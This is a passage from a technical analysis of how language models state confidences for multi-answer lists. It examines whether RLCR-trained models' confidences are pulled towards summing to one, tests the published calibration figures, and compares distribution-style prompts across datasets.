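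Accuracy also differed, and Puri and colleagues acknowledge that single-answer training still gives a more accurate top answer. A model that gets fewer top answers right at the same stated confidence is more overconfident, whatever its confidences add up to. So comparing 0.13 with 0.31 can't by itself show how much of the difference came from the total of the confidences.

### How many answers were correct

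Coverage, Puri and colleagues' measure of how many listed answers were correct, gives an estimate of S. For three-answer RLCR, coverage was 0.27 on HotPotQA-Modified, 0.77 on DDXPlus and 1.38 on MBPP.

The printed formula for coverage divides the number of correct answers by K, which would make coverage a share of the list. But the results table reports a coverage of 1.38, and a share can't exceed 1, so the table must give the number of correct answers per list.

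On its own, the DDXPlus figure could mean either 0.77 correct answers per list or 77% of all answers correct, which would be 2.31 per list. The calibration scores suggest the first reading. If 77% of the answers were correct, an ECE of 0.04 over all answers would put the average confidence at 0.73 or higher. Assuming the ranking follows confidence, the top answer's average confidence would be at least that high, and with its ECE of 0.01 it would have to be correct at least 72% of the time. Well-calibrated confidences in answers with that accuracy have a Brier score of at most about 0.72 × 0.28 = 0.20, but the reported score is 0.24.

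The researchers also trained separate models, on correctness alone, to list two, three, four and five answers. An appendix table gives their coverage on 5,000 questions as 0.78, 0.68, 0.65 and 0.62, and describes these figures as the average number of correct answers per list, but the main text says that this number rises as lists get longer. Multiplying each figure by its list length gives 1.56, 2.04, 2.60 and 3.10, which do rise. If these are the real counts, lists from the model trained to give three answers held about two accepted diagnoses on average, far more than the 0.77 reported for RLCR. A recount from the models' outputs would resolve the discrepancy. The calculations below use 0.77.

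### Why DDXPlus may hide the pull

By the previous section's formula, if a model's confidences summed to one on every list, its average confidence would be too high by 0.243 on HotPotQA-Modified but by only 0.077 on DDXPlus. The model would look far worse on HotPotQA-Modified just because DDXPlus lists average about three-quarters of a correct answer, which is close to one.

The good calibration on DDXPlus is thus weak evidence that the model had learned to choose its totals freely, because the results can't distinguish a model that estimates each diagnosis on its own from one that divides a total of one among three. A longer list or a more accurate model would provide a better test. If the model found 2.3 accepted diagnoses per list of three and its confidences still summed to one, its answers would be underconfident by 0.43 on average.

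Confidences that sum to one explain little of the error on MBPP. The ECE over all answers was 0.33, but a constant total of one would make the average confidence only 0.127 too low. Stating 1/3 for every program would have given an ECE of about 0.13 and a Brier score of 0.26. The trained model's Brier score was 0.34, which is worse than that 0.26 and the 0.25 from always stating 0.5.

The single-answer models are further evidence that something other than the sum made the confidences on this dataset poorly calibrated. Each gives one program and one confidence, so there is no sum across answers, yet RLCR still had an ECE of 0.53, barely better than the 0.56 from training on correctness alone.

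The published averages don't even show whether MBPP's confidences were too high or too low overall. Suppose each of three programs has a 0.46 chance of passing, which is 1.38 divided by three. Two very different lists then give the same scores:

| | Confidences | Total | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident in every program | 0.79, 0.79, 0.79 | 2.37 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| Overconfident in one, underconfident in two | 0.77, 0.115, 0.115 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.36 |

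In the first case there is no pull towards one. In the second the confidences sum to one, but most of the harm comes from how the model divides that total among the answers. The ECE can't distinguish these cases because it discards the direction of each error.

### Do the published scores fit a total of one?

Puri and colleagues report the tendency in a short passage, based on their own inspection. They don't publish the distribution of totals, their average, or the number of lists that summed to exactly one. The abstract of *Escaping the Mode* reports better calibration at the level of the whole list and doesn't mention the totals.

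They do print two DDXPlus lists with confidences, and both sum to exactly 1.00. One is the list of tuberculosis, pneumonia and bronchitis from the previous section. The other concerns a 61-year-old man with chest pain, fever and a cough that brings up blood:

| Diagnosis | Confidence | In the reference diagnosis? |
|---|---|---|
| Pulmonary embolism | 0.45 | No |
| Pneumonia | 0.35 | Yes |
| Tuberculosis | 0.20 | Yes |
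| Total | 1.00 | 2 correct |

The reference for this patient contains nine conditions, so all three answers could have been correct. The model's reasoning treats the diagnoses as competitors. It ranks pulmonary embolism first because the pain came on suddenly, and tuberculosis lower because the patient has no long-standing cough. That approach is sensible for finding a single disease, but the reward counted every condition in the reference.

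The list's Brier score is (0.45² + 0.65² + 0.80²)/3 = 0.42. If the model had given 0.80 to each of the two correct diagnoses and the same 0.45 to the wrong one, the score would have been 0.09 and the total 2.05, but only someone who already knew the reference could have chosen those numbers. The example shows how much a total of one can worsen the Brier score on a multi-label question, but two lists picked for publication can't show how often this happened.

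The averages allow a broader check, because ECE can never be smaller than the gap between average confidence and average accuracy. On HotPotQA-Modified, 0.27 correct answers per list means an average accuracy of 0.09. With an ECE of 0.21 over all answers, the average confidence can be at most 0.30, and the average total at most 0.90. Repeating the calculation for the other two datasets gives:

| Dataset | Correct per list | Lowest possible ECE if every total is one | Reported ECE | Average total implied |
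|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA-Modified | 0.27 | 0.243 | 0.21 | At most 0.90 |
| DDXPlus | 0.77 | 0.077 | 0.04 | 0.65 to 0.89 |
| MBPP | 1.38 | 0.127 | 0.33 | 0.39 to 2.37 |

These limits are inferred from rounded figures. Rounding could raise the upper limits for the first two datasets to about 0.92, which is still below one. The limits also depend on both tables of results covering the same questions. The first dataset is labelled HotPotQA-Hard in the table of calibration scores but HotPotQA-Modified in the table of correct answers. If these were different sets of questions, the limit of 0.90 wouldn't follow.

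If the assumptions hold, the model can't have made every list total one on either HotPotQA-Modified or DDXPlus, but there could still be a strong pull towards one. An average total of 0.90 could mean that 80% of lists totalled 1.00 and the rest 0.50. It could also mean that every list totalled 0.90, in which case the model would have no habit of making lists total exactly one. On the single-label dataset, the training rules also penalised totals above one, so any variation would tend to bring the average below one.

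The scores don't set a useful lower limit on the average total for HotPotQA-Modified. An average of 0.6, for example, would also be compatible with an ECE of 0.21. The claim that totals gathered at one is based on the researchers' inspection, and the averages neither confirm it nor rule it out.

### The whole-list score

The confidence that a list contains a correct answer gives another check, but the result depends on how the researchers calculated that confidence. For mutually exclusive answers, they define it as the sum of the individual confidences. If every HotPotQA list totalled one, the list's confidence would always be 1. Only 27% of the lists contained the answer, so the ECE would be 0.73. The reported ECE is 0.44, so under this definition the average total can be at most 0.27 + 0.44 = 0.71.

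The product formula, defined for answers that can be correct together, leads to a different conclusion. Three confidences of 1/3 give 0.704, and confidences of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 give 0.72. Subtracting 0.27 leaves errors of about 0.43 and 0.45, on either side of the reported 0.44. So confidences that sum to one fit the reported score well if the evaluation code applied the product formula to HotPotQA-Modified, even though that formula is wrong for answers that exclude one another.

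| Rule for the whole list | Expected ECE if every total is one | Average total that an ECE of 0.44 allows |
|---|---|---|
| Sum (answers exclude one another) | 0.73 | At most 0.71 |
| Product (answers are independent) | About 0.43 to 0.45 for fairly even lists | One is possible |

The product rule would not remove the conflict with the answer-level score, which still implies an average total of at most about 0.90. Both scores could be right if the code used the product rule and most lists totalled one while a minority fell well below, or if the code used the sum and the average total was 0.71 or less. In the second case, the pull towards one would be much weaker than the researchers' explanation suggests, although totals would still be far too high for lists that contain the answer 27% of the time.

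### What would settle it

Puri and colleagues' project page links to their code, models and data. The evaluation code would show which rule produced the 0.44 and whether coverage is a count or a share. Computing the totals requires the model's replies, so an evaluator would run the three-answer RLCR model on held-out questions and save the three confidences exactly as written, before any rescaling, along with whether each answer was marked correct.

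The first check is the share of lists that total one, allowing for rounding. A list of 0.33, 0.33 and 0.33, which totals 0.99, should count. If most HotPotQA lists total one and few of them contain the answer, the researchers' account is right. If the totals are spread between, say, 0.5 and 0.9, the model is overconfident on hard questions, but its totals are not particularly pulled towards one.

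A second check is whether the totals change when S does. HotPotQA-Modified suits this check if the evaluator keeps the three conditions Damani and colleagues built into it. A list should be much more likely to contain the answer when both necessary paragraphs are present than when both are missing. If 60% of lists contain it in the first case and 5% in the second, calibrated confidences would total about 0.60 and 0.05 on average. If a model's stated confidences total 1.00 in both cases, the missing evidence is not affecting the total, even if the model shifts confidence sensibly between answers.

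On DDXPlus and MBPP, the evaluator can group questions by how many correct answers similar lists usually contain, then compare each group's average total stated confidence with its average number of correct answers. The grouping has to use something known before marking, such as the type of complaint or the difficulty of the programming task. If the evaluator grouped lists by their marks, even a perfectly calibrated model would look miscalibrated. Lists that turned out to have three correct answers would nearly always have a stated total below three, because some of those answers were correct by luck.

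## Finding the cause of the pull

If the totals in the saved replies cluster around one, an evaluator still has to find out why. The plausible causes are habits learned from text in which listed probabilities add up to 100%, an instruction in the prompt, the training reward, and the way language models generate several labels one after another. More than one may contribute. For instance, a model could learn the habit from text, and reinforcement learning could then fail to remove it. The remedy depends on the cause, since rewording a prompt takes a minute but changing a learned habit probably takes more training.

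### Totals before any calibration training

If the pull comes from text, it should appear before anyone rewards the model for honest confidences. Puri and colleagues don't give calibration scores for the untrained Qwen3-8B, but they do give them for a useful substitute, the model they trained to list three answers and rewarded for correctness alone. Its training replies contained no confidences, so the reward couldn't shape them directly. The researchers asked for confidences only when they tested it. Their scores put these limits on its average stated total:

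| Dataset | Correct per list | ECE over all answers | Average total implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA-Modified | 0.27 | 0.22 | At most 0.93 |
| DDXPlus | 0.79 | 0.10 | 0.49 to 1.09 |
| MBPP | 1.35 | 0.51 | Probably at least 1.80 |

The first two rows again use the fact that average confidence can't differ from average accuracy by more than the ECE. The MBPP row also uses the fact that the ECE is never larger than the average absolute difference between confidence and outcome, so on an average list of three programs these differences add up to at least 3 × 0.51 = 1.53. Let C be the total confidence that an average list gives to correct programs, and W the total it gives to wrong ones. The differences add up to (1.35 − C) + W, so W must exceed C by at least 0.18. If correct programs get at least as much confidence each as wrong ones, C must be at least 0.81 and W at least 0.99, for a total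 of at least 1.80. Rounding in the published scores could lower this minimum to about 1.7.

So before any calibration training, the model's confidences in programs probably totalled well above one, while its confidences in trivia answers totalled somewhat less than one. A tendency to make every list total one doesn't easily explain this difference. A tendency to do so when the answers seem mutually exclusive, as trivia answers do and alternative programs don't, explains it better. But the comparison is imperfect because the researchers trained a separate model on each dataset and may have worded the prompts differently.

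In other studies of models without calibration training, researchers mostly ask about each answer separately, and the confidences then usually sum to more than one. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports average totals of roughly 135% to 315% for four options. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (Wang and Stengel-Eskin, 2025) often found totals above one for Qwen3-8B, the model that Puri and colleagues started from, but it measured confidence by the probability of the word "Yes" rather than by a stated number. Wang and Stengel-Eskin argue that a model can make its confidences consistent "via simple arithmetic" when it lists the answers together. After writing 0.45 and 0.35, for example, it can calculate that 0.20 is left.

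*Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) cites Wang and Stengel-Eskin for the finding that confidences listed together often sum to more than one, but the totals that Wang and Stengel-Eskin plot come from separate questions, so they don't support this claim. If it were generally true, the pull would be much less common than Puri and colleagues' account suggests.

As a baseline, Wang and Stengel-Eskin asked models, including Qwen3-8B, for ten guesses and the probability that each was correct, without mentioning a sum. They used the replies to score confidence in the main answer, but adding up the ten probabilities in each reply would show directly whether the untrained model tends to make them sum to one.

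### Habits learned from text

Election forecasts, pie charts and textbook exercises often list probabilities or shares that total 100%. A language model learns to predict text like this, so it may learn that the last probability in a list should bring the total to 100%. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues more broadly that a model learns how people express confidence, but not how often they are right when they express it.

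This is still a hypothesis. It rests on an argument about how models learn, without any measurement of lists in training text. Puri and colleagues call the tendency a "generative prior", meaning that the model has it before reinforcement learning, but they don't trace where it came from. A direct test would be to train two small models on text that differs only in its lists of probabilities, then compare what their stated probabilities sum to. An easier test would be to compare a model pretrained only on general text with the same model after instruction training. If only the instruction-trained model has the tendency, it probably comes from examples of helpful replies and not from text in general.

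There is some indirect evidence that models treat lists differently from single answers. Jhang cites work by Xiong and colleagues, who found that models asked for one confidence mostly give a number between 80% and 100%, usually a multiple of five. If a model did the same for each of three answers, the total would be between 2.4 and 3.0. The way models usually state a single confidence therefore does not explain a list that totals one.

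The reasoning that Puri and colleagues print with their list of tuberculosis, pneumonia and bronchitis shows what this might look like. The model ranks the three conditions and then appears to divide a fixed amount of confidence among them by rank, without estimating how likely each one is to be in the reference diagnosis. But this is only one example, and the written reasoning may not reflect how the model arrived at the numbers.

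### The wording of the prompt

A model may also give confidences that total one because the prompt requires it. *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) uses a prompt that requires fewer than five possible answers, including "None of the above", with confidences that "must sum to 1.0". This instruction is correct for a single-label question because "None of the above" covers every answer not listed. If an evaluator reused the prompt without that option, or on a multi-label question, the model would have to give a wrong total to follow the instruction.

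It is unclear whether Puri and colleagues' prompt contains such an instruction. Their appendix has a heading for the three-answer RLCR prompt but no prompt under it, and their project page doesn't give the prompt either. The released code should show whether the instruction is there.

The rest of the paper gives conflicting hints about the RLCR prompt. The prompt for the model trained on correctness alone tells it to "think separately" about why each candidate could be correct or incorrect. If the RLCR prompt has the same sentence, it encourages separate judgements. But when the researchers define the confidence of a whole list, they say that the probabilities "must sum to 1" on datasets with one correct answer. That contradicts their own training rule, which allows any total up to one. If the RLCR prompt also says this, the supposed prior could simply be the model following an instruction.

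The prompt could also explain the HotPotQA result for the model trained on correctness alone, because that model needed some instruction to state confidences. An instruction to make the confidences sum to one is a less likely explanation on MBPP, where the totals were probably far above one, unless the model didn't follow the instruction.

### A cap on the total

Besides rewarding correct answers and accurate confidences, Puri and colleagues give a format reward for replies that contain the required tags in the right order. On datasets with one correct answer per question, the model loses this reward if its listed confidences total more than one. The rule is reasonable, since the answers' true probabilities can't total more than one on such a question. But the model can state any total up to one without losing the format reward, even if that total is too high.

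Suppose three answers each have a 0.09 chance of being correct and the model gives all three the same confidence. The calibration loss and the format reward then depend on the total as follows:

| Stated total | Confidence in each answer | Extra Brier loss | Format reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.27 | 0.09 | 0 | Kept |
| 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.012 | Kept |
| 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.044 | Kept |
| 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.059 | Kept |
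| 1.02 | 0.34 | 0.063 | Lost |

Raising the total from 1.00 to 1.02 loses the whole format reward, while lowering it from 1.00 to 0.90 gains only 0.015. If a model started with totals above one, the cap would quickly push them down to one, and only the weak calibration reward would push them lower. Totals could therefore gather at one even if the model had no such habit at the start.

Two findings make it less likely that the cap is the main cause. The model trained on correctness alone had no cap on its confidences, yet their average total on HotPotQA-Modified was at most about 0.93. Both printed DDXPlus lists also total exactly 1.00, even though the cap does not apply to datasets with several correct answers.

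The cap can't explain why totals stay at one, either. Even with the cap, the best total in the example is 0.27, and the calibration reward increases with every step towards it. Something else must have kept the model's total from falling.

### Why reinforcement learning may leave the habit in place

Puri and colleagues trained their models with a modified form of GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). For each prompt, it subtracts the average score of the 32 replies from each reply's score, then makes above-average replies more likely and the others less likely.

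If the confidences in each of the 32 lists sum to one, the lists' scores differ only because some contain the correct answer and others don't, and because some divide the total better than others. Training can therefore teach the model to find better answers and to divide its confidence more sensibly. It can't teach the model that a total of 0.27 would score higher, because no list in the group has a total below one. The researchers leave better exploration, meaning ways to try more varied replies, to future work.

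Their scores on HotPotQA-Modified are roughly what this account predicts. Adding the calibration reward cut the leading answer's ECE from 0.38 to 0.31, while its accuracy stayed at 0.19. If all the calibration error came from overconfidence, the average confidence in that answer fell from about 0.57 to 0.50. The upper limit on the average total fell only from 0.93 to 0.90. The model may have learned to divide its confidence more evenly while leaving the total almost unchanged.

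Even when a list with a lower total does turn up, its advantage is easy to miss. The table gives the reward, leaving out the format reward, for a list that divides its total equally among three answers:

| | Total of 1.00 | Total of 0.27 |
|---|---|---|
| List contains the correct answer | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| List does not contain it | −0.11 | −0.01 |
| Average, if 27% of lists contain it | 0.13 | 0.19 |

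The lower, honest total gains only 0.06 on average. But a list that totals one and happens to contain the answer scores 0.79 higher than a list with an honest total that misses it. In any one group, chance differences in which lists contain the answer can therefore easily hide the benefit of an honest total.

Over many groups the luck averages out. With the rewards in the table, it would take about 120 low-total lists for their average advantage to be twice its standard error, the typical size of a chance difference. If one list in 100 had a low total, the model would produce that many in about 12,000 lists, or 375 prompts. One pass through 25,000 questions, the size of the DDXPlus training set, yields 800,000 lists, which would be more than enough. If only one list in 100,000 had a low total, the whole pass would produce about eight. This is only a rough guide to what training can learn,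 but the argument depends on how rare low totals are.

The researchers sampled replies at a temperature of 0.7, which made rare totals rarer, because any temperature below 1 shifts probability towards text that was already more likely. If a model would write a number 1% of the time at temperature 1, and a single alternative the other 99%, it would write that number only about 0.14% of the time at 0.7.

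Another training choice probably weakened the lesson on the hardest questions. Standard GRPO divides the difference between each list's score and the group's average by the standard deviation of the group's scores. Puri and colleagues left out this division because it can make training unstable when a model is badly miscalibrated. When none of the 32 lists contains the correct answer, only the confidences affect the score, and a single list totalling 0.27 would score about 0.10 above average. On a question where 9 of 32 lists contain the answer and all total one, each successful list would score about 0.64 above average. The division would change these figures to about 5.6 and 1.6. Without it, finding a correct answer on an easier question counts for far more than giving an honest total on one where no list contains the answer.

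Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Aware Reshaping of Reinforcement Signals for Multi-Answer Reasoning*, argue that the division can exaggerate a few early successes, so that the model settles on them before trying other valid answers. They changed how GRPO computes the group's average and standard deviation, giving more weight to replies that the model was less certain about. On four-option questions about time, where several options can be correct, Qwen2.5-7B then chose exactly the right set on 87.5% of questions, up from 82.2%. Their experiments support the general idea that reinforcement learning can stop exploring too early on tasks with several answers. They don't show why totals stay at one, because the models chose options without stating confidences, and Puri and colleagues had already removed the division.

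If the average total on HotPotQA-Modified was at most about 0.90, some lists must have totalled less than one, including some from the model trained on correctness alone. The strict form of the exploration argument, that the model never writes a total below one, then can't be right for the whole dataset. It could still hold on many individual questions, or low totals could have been common but not low enough to show much benefit. Lowering an evenly divided total from 1.00 to 0.90 gains only 0.015, a quarter of the gain from lowering it to 0.27. Researchers could find out which of these happened by saving the totals at several points during training.

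### Writing one label at a time

The last possible cause is the way language models generate labels. Ma, Chochlakis and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Multi-Label Classification Differently*, studied Llama 3 on tasks where a text can have several correct labels. In the SemEval dataset, the task is to identify which of 11 emotions a tweet expresses. Other tasks are to identify emotions in a different collection of texts (GoEmotions), moral values, or the contents of boxes after a series of moves. The researchers gave the model ten worked examples and had it write labels one after another. At each step, they applied softmax to the scores of the possible labels and compared the resulting probabilities.

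At the first step, larger and further-trained versions of the model usually gave nearly all the probability to one label. Once the model had written that label, it gave nearly all the probability to another, which often had almost none before. If these probabilities reflected how well each label fitted, joy and surprise might each get about half the probability at the first step for a tweet expressing both.

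When the model went on to write another label, it often didn't choose the runner-up from the first step. This happened in 48.1% to 69.2% of cases on SemEval, depending on the version of the model, and in 22.2% to 49.8% on GoEmotions. Most of the runners-up it passed over never appeared later in the list either. The probabilities also did little to predict whether the model was about to stop. Ma and colleagues conclude that the model makes a series of single-label choices and doesn't weigh all the labels together.

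How often the model gave more than one label depended largely on the ten examples in the prompt. When more of them had several labels, a correspondingly larger share of its answers did too. Ma and colleagues take this as a sign that single-label formats dominated the model's training. Such training would fit with a tendency to treat answers as if only one can be correct, but they inferred it from the model's behaviour and didn't examine the training text.

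All of these results concern token probabilities, not stated confidences. Softmax makes token probabilities sum to one at every step, but it does not constrain the confidences a model states. For example, the probability of writing "joy" next can be close to 1 while the model states a confidence of 0.60 in joy. So Ma and colleagues' findings only suggest, as a possible cause, that a model that handles labels one at a time may give the first a large share and divide the rest among the others.

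Even that link is uncertain. If stated confidences were simply the token probabilities, the first one in each list would be near 1.00, but in the two printed medical lists it is 0.45 and 0.40.

### Tests that would separate the causes

The easiest tests to run need no training. An evaluator can take Qwen3-8B as it was before Puri and colleagues trained it and ask it the same questions with three different prompts. One prompt doesn't mention a sum, another requires the confidences to sum to one, and the third says that they need not. If the totals cluster around one only when the prompt requires it, the wording is the cause. If they also do so under the other two prompts, the tendency was present before that training.

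To test whether the model gets the last number by subtracting the others from one, the evaluator can write the beginning of the reply and let the model finish it. If the supplied confidences for the first two headache drugs are 0.50 and 0.30, a model that subtracts will give aspirin 0.20. If they are 0.95 and 0.95, they already sum to more than one, so subtraction can't give a valid confidence. A model that judges each drug separately should give aspirin about 0.90 in both cases.

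**Varying K**, the number of answers, separates a fixed total from general overconfidence. The chances below are made up for a hard single-label question, and the last column assumes that the model scales its confidences to total one:

| Answers requested | True total | Leading answer, judged separately | Leading answer, scaled to total one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.44 |
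| 5 | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.38 |

Asking for more answers shouldn't change the chance that the leading one is correct. If its confidence falls as the number of requested answers, K, rises while the total stays at one, the model is adjusting its confidences to sum to one. If the model is only overconfident, the leading answer's confidence should stay about the same and the total should grow. The evaluator should check that the leading answer doesn't change, since a different answer could have a different chance of being correct.

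**Adding a residual option** makes a total of one correct on a single-label question. With "none of the above" on the list, the model can give the three named answers 0.12, 0.09 and 0.06, and the residual option 0.73. If it does so after the same training, the tendency to sum to one was keeping it from reporting low confidence in the named answers. If it still gives the named answers a total of 0.95, it is overconfident in them, and summing to one isn't the main problem. This test won't work on multi-label questions, where the correct total can exceed one even with a residual option.

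**Removing the cap** requires retraining the model with the rest of the reward unchanged. If totals on HotPotQA-Modified then rise above one, the cap was holding them down. If they stay at one, something else is responsible. Moving the cap would be more informative. Totals should gather at 0.80 under a cap of 0.80 if the cap is merely stopping them from rising, and should still gather at 1.00 under a cap of 1.50 if the model has a habit of summing to one.

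**Starting from lists that total less than one** would test the exploration argument. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers could briefly train the model on lists with a wide range of totals, say from 0.10 to 1.00. Assigning the totals at random would show the model that low totals are possible without teaching it which questions call for them. The 32 replies to a prompt would then include different totals, so training could compare their rewards. If reinforcement learning now brings the average down towards 0.27, with lower totals on questions that lack the necessary paragraphs, the earlier model had too few low totals to learn from. If the totals stay spread out at random, the calibration reward is too weak to change them, and the researchers could next increase its weight or restore the division by the standard deviation.

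## Asking for confidences when only one answer can be right

On a single-label question with a complete list of answers, the confidences should sum to one, so a prompt can safely require that they do. The requirement helps because the confidence in one answer then limits the confidence in the others. For example, Qwen3-4B, a small open model, gave its first choice 0.95 and its second choice 0.35 on a multiple-choice question about advertising rules. Only one option could be correct, so if 0.35 was right for the second choice, the first should have received at most 0.65. When another prompt asked for a confidence in each of the nine options and required a total of one, the model kept the same first choice but gave it 0.60.

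An evaluator can make the confidences sum to one by asking for all of them in one reply, or by asking about each answer separately and dividing each confidence by the total. Both methods reduce overconfidence on hard questions, but they can also make confidences too low.

### Asking for a whole distribution

*Don't Miss the Forest for the Trees* (Wang, Ma and Liu, 2025), which gives the advertising example, compares three prompts. All three tell the model to reason step by step. The single-confidence prompt asks for one answer and a confidence in it. The two-guess prompt asks for the best two answers and the probability that each is correct, with no rule about their total. The distribution prompt asks for confidences that cover every possible answer and sum to one.

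On a multiple-choice question, the distribution covers the listed options. Nobody can list every answer to an open question, so the prompt asks for fewer than five candidates plus "None of the above", which covers all other answers. A reply about a patient might give sarcoidosis 0.45, tuberculosis 0.20, lymphoma 0.10 and "None of the above" 0.25. The three named diagnoses sum to 0.75, and "None of the above" brings the total to one.

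The researchers tested six models without any extra training. Three of the datasets are multiple-choice: MedQA (medical examination questions), MedXpertQA (harder medical questions) and MMLU-Pro (questions on many subjects). The other two are open. For HotpotQA, the models had to answer without the supporting paragraphs. MedCaseReasoning asks for diagnoses from case reports, and the researchers kept only the 644 cases that GPT-5 could solve. They scored only the final answer, and these are the resulting ECEs for two of the models:

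| Dataset | Model | Single confidence | Two guesses | Distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedXpertQA | Qwen3-4B | 0.808 | 0.768 | 0.472 |
| MedXpertQA | GPT-4.1 | 0.564 | 0.402 | 0.290 |
| MMLU-Pro | Qwen3-4B | 0.243 | 0.230 | 0.091 |
| MMLU-Pro | GPT-4.1 | 0.172 | 0.092 | 0.045 |
| HotpotQA | Qwen3-4B | 0.647 | 0.572 | 0.322 |
| HotpotQA | GPT-4.1 | 0.290 | 0.206 | 0.170 |
| MedCaseReasoning | Qwen3-4B | 0.612 | 0.568 | 0.340 |
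| MedCaseReasoning | GPT-4.1 | 0.263 | 0.165 | 0.030 |

On these four datasets, the distribution prompt gave the lowest ECE of the three prompts for every model tested. Most of the gain came from lower confidence overall rather than better separation of right answers from wrong ones. GPT-4.1 got about two-thirds of the MedCaseReasoning diagnoses right whether it was asked for a single confidence or a distribution. If its ECE with a single confidence came entirely from overconfidence, its average confidence was about 0.93. With a distribution, the average must have been between 0.62 and 0.69. The AUROC, which doesn't depend on the overall level of confidence, rose only from 0.629 to 0.663.

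Even the best of the three prompts can produce poor confidences. On MedXpertQA, Qwen3-4B was right 17% of the time, and its Brier score with the distribution prompt was 0.395. Always stating 0.17 would have scored better, at 0.14. Wang, Ma and Liu also scored the whole distribution, using a version of the Brier score that runs from 0 to 2, and Qwen3-4B averaged 1.19 on MedXpertQA. Under the usual form of that score, which adds up the squared errors over all the options, giving each of n options a confidence of 1/n scores 1 − 1/n. That is always below 1, so the model would have done better by giving every option the same confidence.

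### Does the required total make the difference?

A distribution prompt requires the model to consider more answers, write more, and make its confidences sum to one. Wang, Ma and Liu ran two further comparisons that help separate the effects of these changes.

In one test, Qwen3-4B was asked for several guesses on MMLU-Pro without being told to make its confidences sum to one. The ECE was 0.230 with two guesses, 0.233 with four, and 0.216 with as many guesses as the question had options. With the distribution prompt, it was 0.091. Replies in the last two conditions both cover every option, so listing the alternatives can't explain the difference between 0.216 and 0.091. The required total is the most likely cause, although the prompts may also differ in how they tell the model to reason.

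The other comparison was with a longer prompt from Damani and colleagues, which tells the model to consider other approaches and list its uncertainties. This prompt cut Qwen3-4B's ECE on HotpotQA from 0.647 to 0.455, but raised GPT-4.1's on MedCaseReasoning from 0.263 to 0.349. The distribution prompt did better than the longer one on both open datasets with all four models tested.

Qwen3-4B's replies were 44% to 55% longer when it had to give a distribution than when it gave a single confidence, and some of the extra text was arithmetic. On the advertising question, the model's first attempt at a distribution gave the five weakest options 0.00 each and added up to 0.90. Raising those five to 0.05 each brought the total to 1.15, so the model cut them to 0.02 each. The leading answer stayed at 0.60 throughout. Because the model reached a total of one by adjusting only the weakest options,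 the total is not evidence that 0.60 was right.

### Too little confidence on easy questions

On MedQA, the easiest of the medical datasets, the distribution prompt often did worse:

| Model | Accuracy with a distribution | ECE, single confidence | ECE, two guesses | ECE, distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 75.6% | 0.224 | 0.181 | 0.044 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 88.3% | 0.029 | 0.044 | 0.096 |
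| GPT-4.1 | 94.0% | 0.053 | 0.041 | 0.073 |

Four of the six models had a higher ECE with a distribution than with a single confidence. Underconfidence is an obvious explanation, because the prompt encourages a model to spread its confidence across several options even when it is nearly always right. A calibration curve, which plots accuracy against confidence, would show the direction of the error. Wang, Ma and Liu published curves only for Qwen3-4B on MMLU-Pro, so the direction on MedQA has to be inferred from the averages.

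Some of GPT-4.1's calibration error must come from underconfidence. Confidence can't go above 1, so in any bin, average confidence can exceed accuracy by at most the share of wrong answers. Over the whole test, overconfidence can therefore add at most 0.060, the overall share of wrong answers, to the ECE. The ECE was 0.073, so at least 0.013 of it came from bins where the model was underconfident.

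Some of DeepSeek-V3's ECE of 0.096 was probably underconfidence. The model got 11.7% of the questions wrong, so its average confidence would have to be 0.979 for the ECE to be all overconfidence. With the single-confidence prompt, its accuracy was 0.888 and its ECE 0.029, so its average confidence was at most 0.917. Asking it to share confidence among the options is unlikely to have raised that average by 0.06. If the average didn't rise above 0.917, at least 0.03 of the ECE was underconfidence, and probably much more.

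DeepSeek-V3's AUROC on MedQA rose from 0.750 with a single confidence to 0.807 with a distribution. The distribution is therefore still better for deciding which answers to check first, even though its numbers are less accurate as probabilities.

### Results after reinforcement learning

Wang, Ma and Liu then trained Qwen3-4B with each prompt, using Damani and colleagues' RLCR reward. Only the final answer's confidence counted towards the reward. A badly formatted reply scored −1, and a distribution that didn't sum to one counted as badly formatted. The ECEs after training on the two open datasets were:

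| Trained on | Tested on | Single confidence | Two guesses | Distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | HotpotQA | 0.054 | 0.045 | 0.029 |
| HotpotQA | MedCaseReasoning | 0.454 | 0.260 | 0.156 |
| MedCaseReasoning | MedCaseReasoning | 0.355 | 0.257 | 0.104 |
| MedCaseReasoning | HotpotQA | 0.582 | 0.475 | 0.244 |

When the model was trained and tested on HotpotQA, the choice of prompt hardly mattered. It mattered much more on MedCaseReasoning, which the model hadn't been trained on. There, training on HotpotQA cut the distribution prompt's ECE from 0.340 to 0.156 but left the single-confidence prompt's ECE at 0.454.

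The 0.029 on HotpotQA is far below the 0.31 that Puri and colleagues reported for three-answer lists without a residual option. The residual option may explain the difference, because it lets the model assign confidence to something other than the listed answers. But the models and the versions of HotpotQA also differ, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Training helped only a little on MedXpertQA. The distribution prompt's ECE fell from 0.472 to 0.451, and the score for the whole distribution fell from 1.19 to 1.12, which is still worse than giving every option equal confidence.

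Mathematics was the one subject where the distribution prompt did clearly worse before training. On OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, Qwen3-4B had an accuracy of 73.4% and an ECE of 0.239 when asked for a single confidence, compared with 67.0% and 0.305 when asked for a distribution. Wang, Ma and Liu suggest that a step-by-step calculation leads to one result, with few plausible alternatives to compare it with. After training, the distribution prompt had an accuracy of 74.0% and an ECE of 0.205, slightly better than the single-confidence prompt on both.

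### Asking about each rival separately

A model that gives several confidences in one reply can make them sum to one by arithmetic, so Wang and Stengel-Eskin ask about each answer in a separate prompt. In their method, DINCO (Distractor-Normalized Coherence), the model produces a main answer and several rival answers, called distractors. They then ask how confident the model is in each answer and divide its confidence in the main answer by the total.

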